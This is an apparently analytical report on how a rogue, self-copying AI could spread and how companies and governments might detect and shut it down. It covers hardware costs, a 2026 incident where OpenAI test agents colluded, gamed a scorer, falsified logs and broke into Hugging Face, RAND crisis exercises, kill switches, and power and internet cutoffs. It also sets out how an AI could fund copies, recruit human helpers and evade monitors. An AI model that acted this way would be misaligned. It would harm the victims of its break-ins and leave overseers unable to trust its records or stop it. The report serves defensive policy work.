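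Some open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, and Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than five trillion. Older or less popular chips can be cheaper to rent. In November, a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory typically rented for about $1.38 an hour, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. That price would halve the cost of running the smallest of these models.

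If copies of that model pooled their income and paid for their H100s a week in advance, they would break even at $921 per copy per week without interference, and their number would grow if they earned more. If providers closed a tenth of the copies each week before those copies earned anything, the rest would have to earn $1,023 each to keep the number steady. If providers closed half, the rest would have to earn $1,841 each, which without closures would be enough to double the number of copies every week.

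There is little evidence that agents can earn this much. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, little more than a fifth of the rent. In a 2025 test they also cite, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a lot since then, so that figure is probably much too low now. Several agents can also share one copy of the weights, because an accelerator can work on many requests at once. If ten agents shared the two H100s, each would need to earn only about $92 a week.

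However, better workers would not necessarily earn much more. Thousands of copies offering the same services would push down the price, and legitimate businesses could run the same open-weight model without having to hide. Honest work therefore seems unlikely to help a rogue AI grow large.

### Would scarce hardware keep a rogue AI small?

Some experts think the need for hardware would prevent a serious outbreak. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs so much computing power. Copying a large model also creates traffic that a network's owner might notice. At 100 megabits a second, a fairly ordinary connection speed, copying 119 gigabytes would take more than two and a half hours, and 5,000 gigabytes would take over four and a half days. Cloud companies can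 check who their customers are, and they have good reason to investigate machines that nobody is paying for.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an AI could steal the money to pay for copies in scattered data centres. It points out that North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. At the prices above, a billion dollars would rent hardware for about 21,000 copies of the 119-gigabyte model for a year. That is 42,000 accelerators, which would be conspicuous at one provider but perhaps not across several hundred. Customer checks would help much more if every provider made them, because a rogue AI could otherwise rent from the providers that didn't.

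An AI could also get around the checks by persuading people to lend it their names, accounts or computers. The UK AI Security Institute found that small open models trained specifically to persuade could rival much larger ones. Some people might help without being persuaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that some could want to free AI systems for ethical reasons, especially as emotional attachments to them grow.

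Smaller models weaken the hardware limit most directly. The institute estimated that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best private ones. By that estimate, anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best by next summer. That model might still be far too large for a home computer, but small models are improving too.

The hardware argument is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which can run only in data centres that people can find and switch off. The copies that are hardest to find would be the weakest, but they could still do harm in large numbers. Thousands of copies, each able to commit ordinary fraud or break into badly protected computers, would be a serious nuisance, and perhaps a disaster if they reached hospitals or power companies. They would be much less likely than the most capable models to outwit a determined effort to remove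 them.

### Slow adoption and society's defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AI will change the world as suddenly as it does in many of these scenarios. They distinguish between what AI can do and how widely people use it. Organisations have to change their working methods, rules and habits to benefit from a new technology. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to take full advantage of electricity. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

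They also argue that safety need not depend on every AI having the right goals. Companies can limit what each system can access, monitor it and build in fail-safes, and defenders can use AI to find security holes before attackers do. They think governments should make society more resilient rather than try to stop AI from spreading, partly because stopping its spread would concentrate the technology in a few companies and create single points of failure.

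Slow adoption of AI would limit the damage a rogue AI could do, because fewer important systems would already be under AI control. But adoption isn't slow everywhere. The UK AI Security Institute looked at more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of just reading data. Slow adoption also wouldn't necessarily slow the spread of copies, because a worm can spread without anyone choosing to install it.

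The case for adaptation is stronger where defenders can act faster than the copies spread. A cloud company can fix a security hole across its whole network in days, but the maker of a $55 television box may never issue an update, and the owner has little reason to replace a box that still plays films.

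## Noticing a loss of control and agreeing that it has happened

Before people can shut down a rogue AI, they have to notice it and agree on what it is. The best evidence on how long this takes probably comes from July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

This was only a partial loss of control. The models were still running for OpenAI's own tests, and the company could stop them once it understood what was happening. Detection should therefore have been easier than with an AI running on strangers' machines, but it still took weeks.

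### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a test but let the test run on |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and rebuild it |
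| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the two cases and tells Hugging Face |

The alert on 19 July came eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet and just over eight days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face. The break-in had been over for almost six days by then, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The delay was 22 days if counted from the alert on 27 June.

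OpenAI launched these agents itself, so their number did not grow on its own. A rogue AI whose copies doubled every three days would have multiplied about 14-fold in 11.5 days and about 160-fold in 22 days.

OpenAI moved much faster after the second alert. Staff began stopping the tests within about five and a half hours and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. But it took them until 23 July to shut down the other work using the same family of models, and on 29 July they found one more version still running. If a company can take ten days to find every running version of a model on its own computers, finding copies on other people's would presumably take much longer.

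The early warnings failed mainly because of how people interpreted them. On 27 June the security tool worked, and the responders correctly identified the test causing the activity, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the alert seem less worrying. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders handling the problem on 5 July did not realise that the messages existed or why they mattered. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

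Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before the agents' owner did. It spotted the attack by using AI to sort through its security alerts, and cut off the agents about two and a half days after they first got in. This was slower than the company wanted, and it has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also lost time trying to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused to process the attackers' commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

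### Whose AI was it?

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that an AI had carried it out but didn't know which model it was or whose. It had already reported the case to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

Each company had only part of the evidence, and they found the answer by comparing what they had. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the attacker's owner had been less willing to share evidence, or had not known that anything had gone wrong, Hugging Face could have taken much longer to find the answer.

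Schneier, a security expert, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The technical facts would have been the same, but governments might have spent the first week deciding how to respond to China.

Other companies had missed similar cases. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard companies look for them. Meta also disclosed a case, and American lawmakers stepped up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

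### What the outside investigators concluded

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

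The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, and their written reasoning shows them looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. The effort was pointless because the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

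Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them from small trials. In every case they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but less so about the records that future investigators will have to rely on. The researchers could not rule out having missed better-hidden tampering, partly because they had to leave much of the reading to AI models that often made mistakes.

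The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the security breach itself, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. Nobody outside the company has therefore published an independent account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

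### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since made pausing the default when its staff are unsure about a serious alert. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

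The important change is that staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop a test. On 27 June the responders knew the activity was real, so under the new rule they could not have dismissed the alert as false. If the system had classed the alert among the most serious, they would have been expected to pause the test two weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI is also building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once and would end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. It plans to specify which teams must respond to each kind of incident, who can halt the work and who can approve a restart. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

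OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so it may do less well on a different kind of problem. The monitoring also relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

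Precautions use computing power and delay training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. A company under pressure from competitors could be tempted to weaken such precautions, especially after a series of false alarms.

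### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

A government would face a harder version of the same problem, because it would have to identify the attacker before choosing a response. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this in four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported the results that October. Current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and policy analysts filled the rest. The players acted as senior national security officials advising the president.

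In the first round, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the organisers told them that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

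The players' plans in the first round depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The first and third plans are incompatible, because the United States would find it very hard to get China's help with a rogue AI if it had mobilised against China. Waiting for certainty would also be risky, because the players feared further attacks. The less they knew about what might come next, the more they favoured aggressive and preventive action.

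They did find some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps seem the most useful result of the exercise, since governments can prepare them now and use them before knowing who is attacking.

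The players also wished that the government already had:

- A team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, find out where it came from and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Much of the expertise is in private companies, so the government would probably need their help.
- A detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, with estimates of the harm that the shutdown itself would do.
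- Backup systems for essential services, and communications that would still be trustworthy if the AI had compromised ordinary networks.
- A private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, set up before any crisis.
- Messages for the public. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment that the response needed.

Many players thought an effective response to the second round might be nearly impossible, because the AI had already spread so far. But the organisers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise gives little evidence of how likely it is. The organisers also told players who or what was to blame. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might still disagree after a week, and China might not believe an American claim that nobody controlled the attackers.

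### A false alarm or a fatal delay

Leaders can shut down networks because of a false alarm, or wait too long when the threat is real. How sure they should be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Suppose that a shutdown costs $20 billion whether or not the threat is real, and would stop all further damage if ordered today. Leaders could instead wait a week and find out for certain. If the threat then proved real, they would suffer a week of damage and still have to pay for the shutdown. With these invented figures, acting now is cheaper on average if the chance that the threat is real exceeds:

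| If the threat is real, waiting a week would cause | Act now if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| $20 billion in damage | 50% |
| $180 billion in damage | 10% |
| $10 trillion in damage, because a shutdown would no longer work | 0.2% |

In the first row, waiting costs $40 billion if the threat is real and nothing if it is not. If there is a 50% chance that the threat is real, waiting therefore costs $20 billion on average, the same as acting now. The last row shows why people who expect an AI to become unstoppable would order a shutdown on very weak evidence. People who expect a slow and manageable outbreak would reasonably want stronger evidence. Two officials could therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to order a shutdown.

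Leaders also have personal reasons to wait. Everyone can see the harm a shutdown does, and if it works, nobody may ever know how bad the alternative would have been. Waiting usually looks harmless at first, as it did to governments in February 2020. A leader who has already ordered one needless shutdown will find the next one even harder to justify.

False alarms also wear responders down. Suppose a company's monitors check a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flag one in 100,000. They would raise ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If there were only one real case a year, staff who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

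A company can tolerate many false alarms if each one only pauses a test, but a government can tolerate very few if each one cuts off the country's hospitals and banks. It therefore makes sense to take minor, reversible steps on weak evidence and save highly disruptive ones for strong evidence. But the minor steps work best while the AI is still on computers that its owner controls, which is also when the evidence is likely to be weakest.

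### Would a capable AI give any warning?

All of this assumes that there is something to notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the most dangerous kind of AI would not reveal itself in time. If an AI had goals that its makers would reject, and understood that people could shut it down if they found out, it would have a strong reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it. The first unmistakable sign of trouble would then come too late for a shutdown to help.

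The argument holds only if an AI has such goals and can hide them from everyone who is looking. Critics reply that AI systems are unlikely to become perfect deceivers all at once, so weaker systems would try first and fail, alerting people while shutdowns still worked. A large group of agents would also have difficulty hiding a plan. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of giving it away, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did. But copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake or all avoid it. Waiting would also be risky for an AI, because its developer might replace it with a newer model within months.

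The July incident supports the critics, at least for current systems. The agents wrote out their plans in plain language and used one internal system so heavily that it crashed. They did not wait in hiding until nobody could stop them. The incident also led OpenAI to pause some of its work and other companies to find break-ins they had missed.

However, warnings help only if people act on them. OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the break-in, but they let one test continue and resumed testing after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. If companies respond only once an incident is public and embarrassing, warnings from weaker systems will help much less than the critics suppose.

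Warnings might also stop while the danger remains. If developers train models not to do whatever the monitors catch, the models may learn to behave well, or they may learn to misbehave only in ways the monitors miss. Both would reduce the number of alerts, so developers could not tell from the drop which had happened. They can test for this by giving a model opportunities to misbehave without apparently being caught, but a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test.

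Early warnings still seem more likely than not, because AI systems vary widely and many are clumsy. But an AI much better than people at deception might give no warning, and better alarms or faster shutdowns would do little against it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop companies from building such a system. Those who count on warnings from weaker systems need to decide in advance which warning would be serious enough to make them stop.

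## Stopping an AI at the company, the data centre and the power supply

The simplest way to stop an AI is for whoever runs its computers to turn it off. If they can't or won't, officials could try to make the data centre, its network providers or the power company act instead. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges these options in six steps, from the most precise to the least precise and most disruptive. The paper comes from a research group at Brown University and covers only the United States.

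| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | The developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and revoke its passwords and keys | The developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
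| Shut down the building | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force others to cut its network links | Network companies, internet exchange points and the data-centre operator | One missed link keeps it online, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| Cut grid power | The power company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI is running abroad |

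Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents can already get around monitoring in tests. Agents have also used accounts and keys that their operators did not know about. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that shutting down a model can take more than one switch, because the most capable systems run across many computers. OpenAI's search for every running version of the models that attacked Hugging Face took ten days.

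Turning off one known machine is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* He worries more that companies would be unwilling to do it, because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps their competitors. Cutting a building's network links from outside is harder, because every company that provides a link has to act.

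The six steps also give less protection than they seem to, because one cause could defeat several of them. A capable AI might deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false monitoring data, or take over the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues therefore think several steps failing at once would not just be bad luck, since a hostile AI would be trying to cause it.

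### An agent on rented machines

In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles to a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues are more interested in a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that investigators can identify.

In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a private model and trains it further for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent on rented capacity in a data centre shared with other companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

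The firm's monitoring shows nothing because the agent has been supplying false logs. Revoking the agent's access doesn't work, because it has created extra accounts under the firm's billing arrangement and nobody has a complete list of them. The developer of the original model can't help much. Its licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

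The data-centre operator should still be able to turn off the rented machines within minutes. But an operator that cut off a paying customer based only on a stranger's claim could be sued, especially if the customer's records showed nothing wrong. It would probably want a court order first. Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

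American judges can issue emergency orders within a day or so and have helped with similar problems before. In 2011 Microsoft used a court order to seize servers from hosting companies in several American cities. The servers controlled Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. But Microsoft had months to prepare. If a court took two weeks to act against an AI whose copies doubled every three days, their number would grow about 25-fold. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting down machines is unlikely to stop an AI that can move to new ones faster than people can find it and order the shutdown.

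### The night Anthropic turned off Fable 5

A company can turn off its own model much faster than that. Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. It also offered a smaller group Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

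The programmer Simon Willison (2026) timed the shutdown with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable replied at 9:57 pm, but the next attempt failed at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which also sold access to Fable, lost it too, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026).

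The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the shutdown was necessary. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned officials about Fable, and that officials feared Chinese access and cyberattacks. Anthropic said the government's evidence was a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

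On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable the next day (Bove, 2026).

The case shows that a company willing to obey an order can withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of customers within hours. That is fast enough for most purposes. If the number of copies of an AI doubled every three days, it would grow by only about 5% in 4 hours and 38 minutes.

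But this was much easier than stopping a rogue AI would be. The officials knew which company to write to, and Fable didn't resist. Customers could only send it requests, so none had a copy of the weights to keep running. The letter also didn't require Anthropic to stop running the models for its American employees.

According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the government had already asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. If Sacks is right, more than 4 hours and 38 minutes passed between the first request and the shutdown, because the company and the government disagreed about the danger.

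### An export rule used as an off switch

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter also didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

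Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

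Neither ground fitted well. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on a remote server did not count, because they never receive the underlying code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

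The government could reply that foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that this probably wouldn't be enough, because the regulations don't count a theoretical chance of extracting a technology as a release of it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

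Export law would be even less useful against a rogue AI, because a company running one on American machines for American users might not be exporting anything. The letter shut down Fable for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that checked its customers' passports could have obeyed the letter and kept serving Americans.

### Batteries, diesel and on-site gas

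Cutting off the grid supply may not stop an AI, because data centres are designed to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over at once and power the computers until diesel generators start. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, which generates electricity for the short time a diesel engine needs to start.

An accident in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 showed how well this works. At about 7 pm, a device protecting a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

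About 1,500 megawatts of data centres then disconnected from the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power, and that the power companies' equipment had not disconnected any of them. Many of these controls count disturbances, and typically switch a site to backup power after three in one minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at or around the time of the third fault to hit the area within a minute, and did not return for hours.

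A larger accident followed on 22 July 2026, when a single line failed and Virginia data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power. Demand on the regional grid fell by almost 4%, and PJM, the grid's operator, took nine minutes to rebalance supply and demand. The engineer Shalin Savalia writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a data centre can go through such an event without losing a single transaction. An AI in one of those buildings would probably have kept running if officials had cut the grid supply to stop it.

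Many data centres store enough diesel to run their backup generators for a day or more. A site using 100 megawatts would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day, or about 20 tanker-loads, so police could stop a large site within days by turning back the tankers. A site with its own gas-fired power station could last much longer, because its fuel arrives by pipeline. One data-centre campus in Utah is getting 4,000 megawatts of gas generators, more than the city of Austin uses, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). To stop a site like that, officials would also have to cut off the gas.

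Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off control, meant for fires and electric shocks, that lets people inside disconnect the batteries as well as the grid. Sending police to the building with a court order and someone who knows the equipment therefore seems more promising than calling the power company.

### Who could order a power cut

Power companies can physically disconnect a large customer, and grid operators order emergency cuts when supplies run short. But Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off a rogue AI's power quickly enough.

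The existing emergency powers have other purposes. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency, so using it to cut off one customer would stretch the law's meaning. A 2015 law allows orders to protect the grid from attack once the president has declared an emergency. That might cover an AI attacking power stations, but probably not one stealing money from hospitals. Texas requires new data centres of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for reducing their demand on the grid during a shortage. That equipment might also be useful against a rogue AI, but the law doesn't provide for this use.

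*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM proposed new reliability requirements for large computing sites in November. The proposals mainly address the worry that data centres leave the grid too easily, not that they are too hard to turn off. The rules might help officials find data centres, since under its draft criteria NERC would register many sites that draw 20 megawatts or more.

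However, running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The 63 H100 accelerators needed for one copy of a five-trillion-parameter model would draw only about 0.1 megawatts, including cooling. A register of the largest sites would miss many places where a single copy could run.

### Chips that need permission to run

Another approach is to build chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed security features of this kind in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). James Petrie described a more detailed design the same year, mainly as a way to enforce export controls:

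1. A regulator issues a licence that allows a particular chip to do a set amount of computing, and signs it with a secret digital key.
2. The chip checks the signature and counts the work it does.
3. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a stricter version in Hall's article. Each data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Batteries and diesel generators couldn't keep the chips running without that message. Cutting a building's network links would also stop its computers, instead of just isolating them.

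Some of the necessary technology is already in use. Before AI chips start, they check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among several users gets a temporary licence from a server and slows down without one. But no widely used AI chip needs a government's permission to keep running, and Nitzberg calls the AI kill switch more of an aspiration than a reality.

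Daily licences look like a better compromise than one-minute or monthly ones. With one-minute licences, a brief fault in the licensing service could stop every chip that depended on it, including those used by hospitals and banks. With monthly licences, a chip would have an average of 15 days left when the regulator refused to renew its licence, and copies of the AI that doubled every three days would multiply 32-fold in that time. With daily licences, the number of copies growing at that rate would rise by at most about a quarter before the last licence expired. If chips renewed their licences a few hours early, a short fault would not stop them.

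Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 article that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. The objection is serious, because an attacker who stole the signing key could keep a rogue AI's chips running, and one who broke into the licensing service could shut down other users' chips. Foreign customers might also refuse to buy chips that the US government could turn off. Days before Reber's article, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in chips made for the Chinese market.

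Licensing would also not cover the millions of accelerators that companies have already bought, and owners with enough skill and time might be able to disable the check. The regulator would still have to work out which chips the AI was using, or stop every licensed chip. Licensed chips therefore seem worth developing for the largest future data centres, but it would be several years before they could provide an off switch.

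### Open-weight models and machines abroad

If Fable had been an open-weight model, the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. Its letter might not have applied at all, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

Cloud companies could still turn off any copies they found on their own machines. Home computers and television boxes have no backup generators, so a power cut would turn off the copies running on them, but it would also black out people's homes. Many of these devices would probably start running the AI again when the power came back.

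An American court can't compel a foreign company with no presence in the United States to shut down its machines. It could order an American cloud company to turn off its servers in Ireland or Singapore, but the Chinese owner of a data centre would answer to the Chinese government. Vermeer thinks local measures could have handled the incidents seen so far, but calls doing the same worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do".

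The copies left running could soon replace those that were shut down. If a shutdown removed 90% of the copies and the rest kept doubling every three days, their number would return to its old level in ten days. Removing 99% would add only another ten days. To keep the number down, defenders would also have to slow the spread, by fixing the security holes the AI was using or cutting the networks through which it reached new machines.

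## Technical ways to cut the internet

Cutting the internet might stop copies of a rogue AI from reaching new machines and from working together, though it would not turn any computers off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could do this quickly, worldwide and without other countries' help. It also considers setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and sending other AI programs to attack the rogue one. All three options are meant for an AI that has already spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe.

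In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer said the question needed asking because people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He found that none of the options was likely to work reliably. He said "we have only bad options left to us" if a hostile AI has spread worldwide.

A network shutdown could aim to stop the AI from copying itself, which for a large model means sending a hundred gigabytes or more. It could also aim to stop existing copies from coordinating, but that is much harder because a message with new instructions might be only a few kilobytes long.

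### Withdrawing the backbone's routes

The core of the internet is a small group of large carriers called Tier 1 networks, such as Cogent in the United States, Orange in France and Tata in India. They exchange traffic with each other for free and can reach every other network without paying anyone. Most other networks buy access from one of them, or from a smaller carrier that does.

To shut down routing, engineers at all the Tier 1 networks would have to withdraw their routes at nearly the same time. A withdrawal is an ordinary BGP message that tells neighbouring networks that the sender can no longer reach certain addresses. After the withdrawal, a provider in Nairobi that gets all its foreign connections from one Tier 1 network would have no route to Frankfurt and would discard traffic addressed there. Networks in Frankfurt would also have no route back to the provider. Vermeer thinks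 this would make nearly the entire internet unreachable.

The carriers could also refuse all new routes and ignore their neighbours' withdrawals of existing ones. Other networks would then keep sending traffic to carriers that could not deliver it, instead of routing around them. In 2020 an American carrier accidentally did something similar and made its own outage worse.

The main obstacle is that most Tier 1 networks are probably outside the United States. The American networks acting alone might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, but other countries would stay connected to each other. There is also no official list of Tier 1 networks, so officials would have to use rankings of how many other networks depend on each carrier to work out whom to call.

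Carriers also set their own routing policies, so one instruction would not have the same effect everywhere. Many have monitoring systems that would treat a mass withdrawal of routes as a mistake and reverse it or filter it out. Engineers at every company would first have to find and disable these safeguards, without knowing how other companies' safeguards would react.

### The routes that would survive

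Even a perfectly coordinated withdrawal might disconnect less than Vermeer expects. In *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet* (2020), Arnold, He and colleagues modelled which networks the big cloud companies could reach without the Tier 1 carriers or any other carrier they paid. Google could still reach 89.9% of all networks and Amazon 82.2%. When the researchers also removed the next rank of large carriers, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM could each still reach at least 76%.

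The cloud companies can do this because they have connected directly to thousands of other networks, mainly to save money and speed up their services. Smaller networks have done the same on a smaller scale. In the same data, only 51 networks had at least 1,000 others as direct or indirect customers, but 8,374 could reach at least 1,000 others without the large carriers (Arnold, 2020, *Unpacking a flattened Internet*).

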